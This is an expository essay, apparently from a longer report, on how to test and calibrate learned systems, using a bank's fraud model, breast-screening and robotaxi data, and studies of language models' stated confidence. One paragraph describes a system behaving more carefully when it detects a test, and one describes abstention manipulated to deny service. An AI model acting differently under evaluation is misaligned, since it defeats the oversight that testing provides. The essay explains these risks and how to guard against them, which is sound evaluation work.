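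The target also needs a suitable unit. Littlewood and Strigini suggest failures per hour for a system that controls a dangerous process continuously, and failures per demand for one that acts only in an emergency, such as a nuclear reactor's shutdown system. For aircraft controls they prefer a rate per flight, because the danger is greatest at take-off and landing. The bank's model decides one payment at a time, so a rate per decision is natural, but it can make the target sound stricter than it is. One missed fraud per 100,000 payments amounts to two of the day's 200 frauds, or 1% of them.

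### The rule of three

Suppose the model's true rate of serious failure is *p*, and staff check *n* decisions drawn at random. If failures are independent of each other, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The bank wants *n* to be so large that a model with an unacceptable *p* would get through without a failure at most 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

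Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* for small *p*, *n* is about 3/*p*. So if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

For a target of 1 in 100,000, the bank needs about 300,000 verified decisions without a serious failure. At 500 random checks a day, that takes 600 days.

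If staff find one failure, the bank has to calculate how likely a bad model would be to produce no more than one. This probability is the chance of none plus the chance of exactly one, and it falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 4.74/*p*. The number of decisions required rises to 474,000, and rises again with each further failure.

| Serious failures found | Verified decisions needed | Days at 500 a day |
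|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 600 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 948 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 1,260 |
| 3 | 775,000 | 1,550 |

The bank should choose its row before testing starts. Suppose it plans to stop at 300,000 decisions but continues to 474,000 whenever it finds one failure. A model with a true failure rate of one in 100,000 then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5 to about 7.6 per cent.

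A model that meets the target can also fail the test. One that makes a serious mistake once in 200,000 decisions, half the rate the target allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 300,000 checks without one. A model with a tenth of the target rate has a 74 per cent chance. To have a good chance of showing within 600 days that its model meets the target, the bank needs a model that is much better than the target.

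### Checking answers takes longer than producing them

The model makes 300,000 decisions in a day and a half, but a decision counts towards the test only when someone has checked whether it was right. For a payment that went through, this might mean phoning the customer. Butler and Finelli (1993) noticed the same difficulty with flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Testers have to work out whether each answer is correct, so a test often takes longer than the program needs to run. The bank could halve its 600 days by adding a second team of checkers, but a faster computer would not help.

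Customers do some of the checking for free, because the bank can count each complaint as a failure. If ten customers report emptied accounts on one day, the bank can be nearly certain that the model has missed its target, because at a true rate of two a day the chance of ten or more is below 1 in 20,000. A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence that the model is meeting its target. Some victims don't notice for weeks, and others are too embarrassed to report that a swindler talked them into paying, so the bank can't count a decision as correct just because nobody has complained.

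The bank can test for wrong blocks much faster. Suppose it also decides that the model may block an honest house deposit no more than once in 100,000 payments. This mistake can occur only among blocked payments. If the model blocks 360 payments a day, two such mistakes a day would be one in every 180 blocks, so by the rule of three staff would need to verify only 540 blocks without finding a mistake. They could do that in two days, although the bank should spread the checks over a longer period because two days may not be typical. The 600 days apply to failures hidden among the 199,640 payments a day that the model lets through.

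### Rates too low to test

Targets for aircraft are far stricter than the bank's. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

They then ask what someone with no earlier opinion about the software could conclude from a long test without failures. Under their assumptions, after *t₀* hours without failure, the chance of running a further *t* hours without failure is *t₀*/(*t* + *t₀*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and of another 10,000, one in eleven. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the tester would first need a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

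Butler and Finelli reach a similar figure from a standard method of testing equipment. If a system may fail once in a billion ten-hour flights, testers running a single copy should expect to wait over a million years for one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they should expect to wait 114 years. This kind of testing is practical only for a system that is rarely used and quick to test. If people consulted the system once a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough.

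Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini followed a command-and-control system from its 40th failure in testing to its 130th. Total running time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so those found later cause failures only rarely, and removing each one improves reliability little. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one.

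Engineers also can't run two programs and assume that they won't fail together. In experiments, using separately written programs together improved reliability somewhat, but much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. This is partly because inputs that are hard for one program tend to be hard for the other. For example, two fraud models from different suppliers could easily miss the same new scam.

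Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how much test driving self-driving cars would need. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, running round the clock at 25 miles an hour. If their death rate matched the human one, estimating it to within 20 per cent would take the same cars about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no worse.

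The bank's target is achievable because it applies to single decisions and allows two failures a day. If the bank wanted a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, it would need 30 million checks, which would take its present staff 164 years.

Another solution is to demand less of the software. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines never let engineers assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so the rest of the protection has to come from separate equipment. The bank could similarly add a written rule that holds any transfer of more than half a customer's balance to a new recipient until the customer confirms it. Testing whether the model's rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes only 60 days. If it is, and the rule catches nine in ten of the frauds that the model misses, the two together meet the target. But the bank has to measure the rule on the frauds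 the model misses, because these may be harder to catch than most.

### What earlier evidence buys

Bayesian inference takes account of what the bank knew before testing, which the rule of three ignores. The bank states how probable it considers different failure rates, then uses the test results to revise those probabilities. "95 per cent confidence" then means that the bank considers it 95 per cent probable that the model meets the target, whereas under the rule of three it means that a model worse than the target would pass at most 5 per cent of the time.

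Ordinary Bayesian methods require a probability for every possible failure rate, but nobody has grounds for that much detail. When a test produces few or no failures, the invented details can determine the result. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what she can defend, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below some engineering goal. The method then considers every set of probabilities consistent with her statement and uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

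Suppose the bank is 90 per cent sure its model makes a serious mistake at most once in 10 million decisions. If staff find no failures, the least favourable assumption is that there is a 90 per cent chance the failure rate is exactly 1 in 10 million and a 10 per cent chance it is just above 1 in 100,000. The second rate is just above the target because a model that only just misses it is the hardest bad model to detect. Before the test, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of a good model. A good model has a 99 per cent chance of getting through 75,500 checks without a failure, and the bad one has a 47 per cent chance. A clean result is therefore about 2.1 times as likely from the good model, which raises the odds to 19 to 1, or 95 per cent. The bank reaches 95 per cent confidence in 151 days instead of 600.

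If the bank is only 10 per cent sure beforehand, it needs about 519,000 checks by the same calculation, or 1,039 days. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for cars. With 90 per cent prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. With 10 per cent prior confidence, it takes 476 million miles, well above Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

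A single failure greatly increases the number of checks this method requires. The bank has said that a good model fails at most once in 10 million decisions, which leaves open that it fails only once in a billion. A model that reliable would be very unlikely to fail during testing, so a failure is strong evidence that the model is bad. If 1 in a billion is the best rate the bank considers possible, its requirement rises from 75,500 checks to about 996,000, more than twice what the ordinary calculation requires after one failure. An organisation that uses its earlier confidence to reduce testing has to accept this increase if a failure casts doubt on that confidence.

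The conclusion then depends on where the 90 per cent comes from. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, would start with the fraction of similar, similarly verified systems that turned out to be sound, and reduce it if the records are doubtful. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all *n* earlier projects and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). She therefore needs eight successes out of eight to reach 90 per cent. Someone must also have established in each project that the product met its target, and few suppliers of learned models could show such a record.

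A simple safeguard is a better source of prior confidence than the learned model itself. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a subsystem that brings a car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. The bank's rule on large transfers serves the same purpose. But Zhao and colleagues say that nobody has solved how to justify enough prior confidence for the safety levels people want from cars. In a mailing-list discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini, a co-author of both studies, similarly wrote that Kalra and Paddock's conclusion is right if accident-free driving is the only evidence.

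### What can invalidate the count

All these calculations assume that the tested decisions resemble future ones. The test therefore has to match the system's operational profile, which is the mix of cases and conditions it handles in real use. If the bank tested the system on a purchased collection of old payments, half of them fraudulent, the result would not give the failure rate for its own payments. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and they knew of no way to convert one figure into the other. Random samples of the bank's own payments avoid this problem, but only for the period they cover, so a test that ran from January to October would miss the Christmas rush.

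The failures also have to be independent. Fraud comes in waves, so one successful trick may empty dozens of accounts in a weekend and then disappear. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated how an assessor's confidence changes if she suspects that each outcome depends on the one before. Her confidence rises at first as the system works without failure, but eventually it falls, and with enough further success it approaches zero. This happens because a very long clean run might mean only that easy conditions have persisted. If fraudsters leave the bank alone for three months, 45,000 clean checks are little evidence of how the model would handle an attack.

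Updates cause more trouble because the supplier may replace the model well before 600 days have passed. If it does so every 90 days, the bank can make only 45,000 checks on each version. By the rule of three, a clean record then supports a failure rate no better than 1 in 15,000. Forecasting from the trend in earlier versions is not a safe way around this limit. Zhao and colleagues tried it with 51 months of Waymo data on how often human drivers had to take over from the company's self-driving cars. After some correction, their statistical models could forecast the next takeover quite well, but they advise against using such forecasts to decide whether a car is safe. The latest change might have made the system much worse, and the forecast would not reflect this until the next failure. Nor can the bank simply add together the checks from different versions as if they came from one.

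Outputs that vary from run to run create a different problem, because one successful run is weak evidence that the system can handle a case dependably. Suppose the bank uses an AI agent, a language-model program that carries out a task in several steps, to settle disputed payments. If the agent succeeds nine times in ten on a certain case, the chance that it succeeds eight times in a row is only 43 per cent.

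Two agents with the same average success rate can also fail in very different ways. One might always settle the same 90 per cent of disputes correctly and always get the other 10 per cent wrong, in which case the bank could learn which disputes to keep away from it. Another might have a one in ten chance of failing at any dispute, so sorting the cases would not help. Testers have to run the same cases many times to tell these agents apart, which is why Vardi and Sedoc's practice of repeating and rewording questions is useful here. They also need many different cases, because running 300 disputes 1,000 times each would give the bank 300,000 results about only 300 disputes.

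A system may also behave differently when someone is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while the test lasted. Its engineers designed the software to do this, but a learned system could do something similar without anyone intending it, if test cases differ from real ones in some detail that affects its output. A language model, for instance, might answer more carefully when a customer's name and address look made up. Clean test results, however many, would then not show how reliable the model is on real payments. The bank can avoid this problem by sampling live decisions after the model has made them, so that nothing in the input distinguishes the payments that staff will check.

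### What the records have to contain

Salako and Muhammad also studied what assessors lose when records are incomplete. Their example is a safety monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. It can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by allowing a dangerous movement. They compared an assessor who knows which type of failure occurred with one whose records show only that the monitor failed.

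The missing detail can make an enormous difference after a single failure, though it makes none before then. In one example, the monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions before its first mistake. An assessor who took account of the type of failure needed about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain her earlier confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who ignored it. With weaker prior evidence, no number of further correct decisions was enough to restore that confidence.

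This happens because a sound monitor might almost never make one of the two mistakes, so that mistake is strong evidence that the monitor is not sound. An assessor who knows only that one failure occurred can't infer this, and her calculation is too optimistic even though her method is conservative. When the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest. Their figures come from mathematical examples, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the assumed prior evidence, but recording the type of failure takes the bank almost no effort.

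The bank should therefore log each serious failure as a missed fraud or a wrong block, along with the model version, the payment details and the conditions at the time. Someone who has not seen the model's score should determine the right answer. This takes particular care with blocked payments because, as Salako and Muhammad point out, an intervention can change the events that would have shown whether it was necessary. When the model blocks a payment, nobody sees whether fraud would have followed, so staff have to find out from the customer whether she meant to pay.

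### AI in Swedish breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden is an example of strong evidence about a learned system. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard procedure or to screening with AI support. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

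The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are close to what the bank would call a serious failure. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had planned to accept the AI if its rate was at most 20 per cent higher than the standard rate. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was just below the limit of 1.20, so the AI passed narrowly.

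Press reports presented this as a 12 per cent reduction in interval cancers. That is the observed difference, 82 cases against 93, but the confidence interval runs from a large reduction to an 18 per cent increase. The trial showed that the AI procedure was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

Other results were more clearly favourable. Screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the other, and correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that the radiologists' reading work fell by 44 per cent. The rise in detection needs careful interpretation, however, because it was much larger than the fall in interval cancers. By the counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), screening found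 76 more cancers with AI (338 against 262), but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other additional cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Later rounds should help to distinguish between the two.

Random assignment avoided several of the problems the bank faces. Both groups came from the same population in the same period, so a change in the mix of cases would have affected them equally. The researchers still had to wait two years after each screening to find out which cancers it had missed. Even with over 100,000 women, they had only 175 interval cancers to compare.

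The trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography device, and the radiologists had moderate to high experience, according to ecancer. A hospital with a different system or less experienced staff can't assume the same results. Most importantly, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial supports letting the AI decide whether a second person should look. This gives the AI much less authority than letting it clear women by itself. Gommers says the results do not support replacing health professionals.

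### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes how often its robotaxis crash when operating without a human driver. The figures cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, based on police-reported crashes. It adjusts the human rates to reflect the streets where its cars drive most, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

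By this comparison, Waymo's cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The company reports 55 fewer such crashes, which implies about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. Even with so few crashes, the difference is far too large to be luck. By the same reasoning as for the bank's failures, an observed 3 gives an upper bound of about 7.8 crashes, about a seventh of the human figure. Waymo also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury, or 841 fewer. The improvement varies greatly by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, against an expected 404, and 88 in front-to-rear collisions, against an expected 169.

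The comparison has weaknesses, some of which make Waymo look worse than it is. Companies have to report even minor contacts by self-driving cars, whereas many human crashes never reach the police. Waymo corrects for this in its count of all injuries but not in its count of serious ones, and the correction uses a national estimate that may not fit each city. The human benchmark excludes motorways, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped beforehand. The results provide little evidence about driving on country roads or in snow. Waymo is also assessing its own product, although it uses legally required crash reports and publishes enough detail for outsiders to repeat the work.

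The total of 271.3 million miles is close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but it does not answer their question. They required 275 million miles without a death, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo's comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark also covered every kind of American road, and their calculation assumed that the vehicle would not change, whereas companies update their cars as the miles accumulate. Waymo has strong evidence that its cars cause fewer injuries in the places where they operate, but much weaker evidence about deaths.

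Kalra and Paddock asked whether a company could prove its cars safe before releasing them to the public. Waymo collected most of its evidence by carrying passengers, so people in and around its cars were exposed to a risk the company was still measuring.

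## Choosing which outputs to act on

The bank has to choose the probability of fraud above which the model blocks a payment, and decide whether staff should review some payments first. These choices largely determine how many frauds get through and how many honest customers have to wait, so the bank must make them before it can test whether the model meets its target.

### From a probability to an action

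Suppose a wrongful block costs £10 in staff time and annoyance, and a missed fraud costs £490. If a payment has probability *p* of being fraudulent, blocking it costs (1 − *p*) × £10 on average, because a block does harm only when the payment is honest. Letting it through costs *p* × £490 on average. Blocking is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × 10 < *p* × 490

which rearranges to *p* > 10 / (10 + 490), or 2 per cent. In general, an organisation should act when the probability exceeds the cost of a wrong action divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of wrongly not acting.

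Elkan (2001) derives this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and points out that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Of 50 payments with a 2 per cent probability of fraud, 49 are legitimate on average. Blocking all 50 costs the bank £490, the same amount it would lose by letting the one fraudulent payment through.

The costs can differ from payment to payment. In Elkan's example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, approving an honest one earns 2 per cent of it, refusing an honest one costs $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may lead to an arrest. A bank should then refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15 per cent, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4 per cent. For a house deposit, if a wrong refusal costs the buyer £2,000 and a missed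 fraud costs £38,000, the threshold is 5 per cent. A bank that counted only its own losses would refuse too many deposits.

The threshold also depends on whether the organisation cares about average costs or the worst ones. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) examines a model that reads breast images. On average, a missed cancer cost about ten times as much as a false alarm, which implies a threshold of about 9 per cent. In the worst scenarios, with many large claims, a missed cancer cost 82 times as much as a false alarm in screening and 44 times as much in diagnostic examinations. The thresholds then fell to 1.2 and 2.2 per cent, so the model would flag far more women for further tests.

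### When 2 per cent does not mean 2 per cent

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 2 per cent of the payments given a 2 per cent probability of fraud turn out to be fraudulent. If only 0.5 per cent of them are, blocking one costs 0.995 × £10, or £9.95, on average, while letting it through costs 0.005 × £490, or £2.45. At 400 such blocks a day, the extra £7.50 per block would cost the bank over £1 million a year. This can happen even if the model ranks every payment correctly by risk, which is why *To do or not to do* (2021) argues that cost thresholds need calibrated probabilities rather than scores that only rank cases.

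Miscalibration often comes from the mix of cases in the training data. Frauds are so rare that developers may add extra ones, or drop honest payments, until half the training data is fraudulent. Elkan shows that the bank can correct for this by converting the model's probability to odds and multiplying them by the real odds of fraud divided by the odds in the training data. A score of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1. The training odds were 1 to 1 and the real odds are 1 to 999, so the corrected odds are 19 to 999, a probability of about 1.9 per cent, which is just below the bank's threshold. The correction assumes that frauds look the same in the training data as in real payments, and that only their proportion differs.

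Calibrated probabilities also let an organisation work out its new threshold when costs change, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains. If the bank revised its estimate of the cost of a wrongful block to £20, it would raise its threshold to 3.9 per cent without changing the model.

### Measuring and correcting calibration

To measure calibration, the bank groups past payments by their stated probability and compares the average probability in each group with the share that were fraudulent. A plot of these pairs is a reliability diagram, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two figures, weighted by the number of cases in each group. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) warns that this error depends on how the cases are grouped,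 and that a model can bring it close to zero by giving every case the overall average. If 0.1 per cent of payments were fraudulent, a model that gave every payment that probability would be perfectly calibrated but would never block a payment.

A low overall error can also hide the problem that costs the bank money. If 1,000 payments a day score about 2 per cent and only 0.5 per cent of them are fraudulent, they add less than a hundredth of a percentage point to the expected calibration error, because they are a tiny share of the 200,000 payments. The bank should look at the groups near its threshold. Among 1,000 payments scored at 2 per cent, it should find about 20 frauds. If it finds only five, the scores are almost certainly too high, since accurate scores would give five or fewer less than once in 10,000 samples. Staff could check 1,000 payments in two days if they used all 500 of the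 daily checks they normally spend on flagged payments.

Another common measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she really believes. But the score depends both on calibration and on how well the model separates frauds from honest payments, so a poor score doesn't show which of the two is at fault.

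The two standard corrections both use cases that the developers kept out of training. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that maps scores to observed frequencies. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down, which allows more complicated shapes but needs more data. Neither can move a fraud above an honest payment that the model ranked higher. Rabanser (2025) finds in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that calibration alone can't fix ranking errors.

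If the bank uses a single threshold, it needs to find only the score at which 2 per cent of payments are actually fraudulent. If that score is 8 per cent, it blocks payments that score above 8 per cent. If it uses different thresholds for different payment amounts, it has to correct the whole scale. Either correction can go out of date when the payments change.

### Leaving uncertain cases to people

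A threshold forces the model to decide every payment, whereas selective prediction lets it decide only the cases it is surer about and leaves the rest to staff. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who showed in 1970 how to balance errors against the penalty for declining to decide. The two basic quantities in selective prediction are coverage, the share of cases the model decides, and selective risk, the error rate among those cases.

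When the model decides every payment, it makes 240 errors a day, made up of the 40 missed frauds and 200 wrong blocks given earlier. The bank passes the 500 least certain payments to staff, and these contain 100 of the errors. Coverage falls to 99.75 per cent, and the error rate on the model's own decisions falls from 0.12 to 0.07 per cent. If the bank passed on 2,000 payments containing 180 of the errors, the rate would fall to 0.03 per cent, but this would be four times what staff can handle. The model would be wrong on only about one in 19 of the extra 1,500 payments, compared with one in five of the first 500.

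Small changes in coverage cause large changes in workload. Going from 99.75 to 99.5 per cent doubles the number of cases for review. With a fixed threshold, the queue also grows when fraudsters try something new, which is when the bank most needs its staff. The bank has to decide beforehand what happens to the 501st case. The simplest option is to apply the 2 per cent rule to it.

It also matters which 500 cases staff see. Suppose a check costs £3, including the customer's wait, and always gives the right answer. Checking a payment with a 2 per cent probability of fraud then saves £6.80, because approving or blocking it automatically would cost £9.80 on average. At 50 per cent, blocking costs only £5 on average, so a check saves £2. Checks save money when the probability of fraud is between about 0.6 and 70 per cent, and they save most near the 2 per cent threshold, where nearly every payment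 is honest. A queue sorted by risk would therefore not put the most valuable checks first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes a similar distinction for answers from language models, and credits a review with repairing an answer only under rules fixed in advance.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they misjudge one in ten payments, honest and fraudulent alike, checking is worthwhile only when the probability of fraud is between about 0.9 and 10 per cent. Above 10 per cent, the bank does better to block the payment without a review, because releasing a fraud by mistake costs far more than blocking an honest payment. *READY or Not* (2026) therefore evaluates the person and the system together. If reviewers make 50 mistakes on the 500 payments they check each day, these add to the 140 errors the model makes by itself, for a daily total of 190.

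Developers can also train a model to answer "I don't know", which *GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes from deferral by the organisation using the model. A bank can change its deferral threshold in an afternoon, whereas a model's learned tendency to abstain depends on its training. Sometimes "cannot tell" is the correct result, for example when a patient's records don't contain enough information to settle a question. The hospital then has to decide separately whether a doctor should look at the case.

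Abstention can be abused. Rabanser shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny people service while its accuracy stays high. A bank could make its model report high uncertainty for customers from one district, then leave them waiting for review without refusing them. One defence is to check the model's calibration on those customers, which would show that its predictions were correct far more often than its reported uncertainty implied.

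### Conformal prediction

Calibration describes probabilities, but an organisation may prefer a limit on how often it misses the right answer. Conformal prediction provides such a limit by returning a set of possible answers. Suppose the bank has another model that sorts complaints by cause: a stolen card, a scam, a shop's mistake or a forgotten subscription. The bank will accept missing the true cause in 10 per cent of complaints. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets out the usual version of the method, which works as follows.

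1. Staff take 999 past complaints whose causes they know and which the developers did not use in training.
2. They give each complaint a score for how badly the model's output fits the true cause. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that cause, so a true cause given 70 per cent scores 0.3.
3. They sort the scores and take the 900th smallest, because the new complaint will make 1,000 and 90 per cent of 1,000 is 900. Suppose this score is 0.85.
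4. For a new complaint, they score every possible cause in the same way and keep those that score 0.85 or less, which means every cause to which the model gives at least 15 per cent.

The bank can act on the model's output when it leaves only one plausible cause for a complaint, such as a stolen card with a probability of 95 per cent. If the model gives a stolen card 70 per cent and a scam 20 per cent, both are plausible and a person has to choose between them.

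The method works because, if the new complaint comes from the same source as the old ones, the score of its true cause is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 900. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model produces larger sets, which make more work for staff, but it doesn't miss the true cause more often.

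The argument fails if new complaints differ from old ones. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) shows that a weaker guarantee, 90 per cent minus an allowance, still holds for some kinds of changing data. A new type of scam may change the data in ways that this result doesn't cover.

Even if nothing changes, the 90 per cent guarantee holds only on average. Suppose rare complaints make up a tenth of the total. If the sets contain the true cause for 95 per cent of common complaints but only 45 per cent of rare ones, the average is still 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90 per cent. The bank would meet its guarantee even though the sets missed the true cause of more than half of the rare complaints. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews and builds on a result showing that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 90 per cent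 for each individual kind of case unless it lists every possible answer. The bank can instead calibrate separately for groups it defines in advance, provided it has enough past cases in each.

Small groups give less dependable results. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes how coverage varies with the calibration cases used. By its formula, true coverage usually falls between 88 and 92 per cent with 999 cases, and between about 83 and 95 per cent with 99. To limit misses to one in 100,000, the bank would need at least 99,999 calibration cases before the method could exclude any answer.

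The 90 per cent guarantee applies to all the sets together, but the bank acts automatically only on those with a single answer. If 400 of 1,000 complaints produce a single answer and all 100 permitted misses fall among them, the bank is right in only 75 per cent of the cases it acts on. It therefore has to measure accuracy on single-answer cases separately. The average guarantee is also useless for the fraud model, because a method that always answered "honest" would meet it. For that model, the bank would have to calibrate on frauds alone, so that the sets for 90 per cent of frauds include "fraud".

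### How far to believe a language model's stated confidence

A language model computes a probability for each word it writes, but suppliers often keep these from customers. A bank that used a model to sort complaints would probably have to prompt the model to state its confidence in each decision. Stated confidence has been too high on average. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found an average stated confidence of 88 per cent and an accuracy of 79 per cent.

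The accuracy of a model's stated confidence depends partly on how hard the question is. Michael and colleagues asked 11 models, all now old, to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and to state the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated an average probability of 34 per cent, but the true probability was under 10 per cent. When it could be up to 20 years out, they stated 80.5 per cent and the true probability was 92 per cent. Their confidence rose as the task got easier, but by less than it should have. The models that reason at length before answering did much better on this task, with a correlation of 0.94 between stated and true probabilities, compared with 0.48 for the others.

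The 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam were chosen partly because earlier models got them wrong, so one would expect models to be overconfident on them. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports errors above 80 points at launch, on a measure similar to expected calibration error. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, noticed a marked improvement in April 2025, and the most accurate entry now has an error of 39 with 54.8 per cent of its answers right. Some of this progress comes from higher accuracy rather than better self-knowledge, since a model that claimed 94 per cent confidence on every question would also have an error of 39 at that accuracy. The runner-up has an error of 20 with only 46.5 per cent right, so its stated confidence must be closer to its accuracy.

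ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. A model that guessed at random and admitted it would have a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 did worse. The authors stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. This is a thin example, because its score and that of the winner, Claude Opus 4.6, both round to 0.103. The contrast with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a newer and smaller model than some it lost to, is more telling, since it scored 0.367.

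Newer models from different suppliers still differ in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined answers with a stated confidence of 90 or more. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence in these answers was about 98 per cent, but about 82 per cent were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested models on naming the author of a text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 16.9 per cent of the time, with a stated confidence of 14.9 per cent, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5 per cent of the time, with a stated confidence of 43 per cent.

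That last study also shows how abstention can help. Opus 5.5 stated a confidence of 25 per cent or more for only 18 per cent of its answers, but 76 per cent of those were right. Someone who ignored the rest would have had a useful tool for about one text in six. Gemini 4 Carbon, whose overall accuracy was almost the same, reached that confidence level for 29 per cent of its answers, but only 53 per cent of those were right.

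A system's confidence estimates can be useful for ranking its outputs even when the estimates are far too high. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose open mathematical conjectures that it estimated it could probably settle. On the 87 that survived an audit, its estimated chance of success averaged 62 per cent, but it settled only 9, or 10 per cent. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75 per cent chance, and 5 of the other 70. With so few successes, luck may explain some of the difference, but a mathematician with limited time would still do well to start with those 17.

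On other tasks, a model's confidence barely helps to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging a writer's age. Claude Fable 5's confidence was only slightly higher when it was right, GPT-5.6 Sol's was unrelated to whether it was right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was higher when it was wrong. If a bank had staff check only Gemini's least confident answers on this task, they would tend to check correct answers and miss errors.

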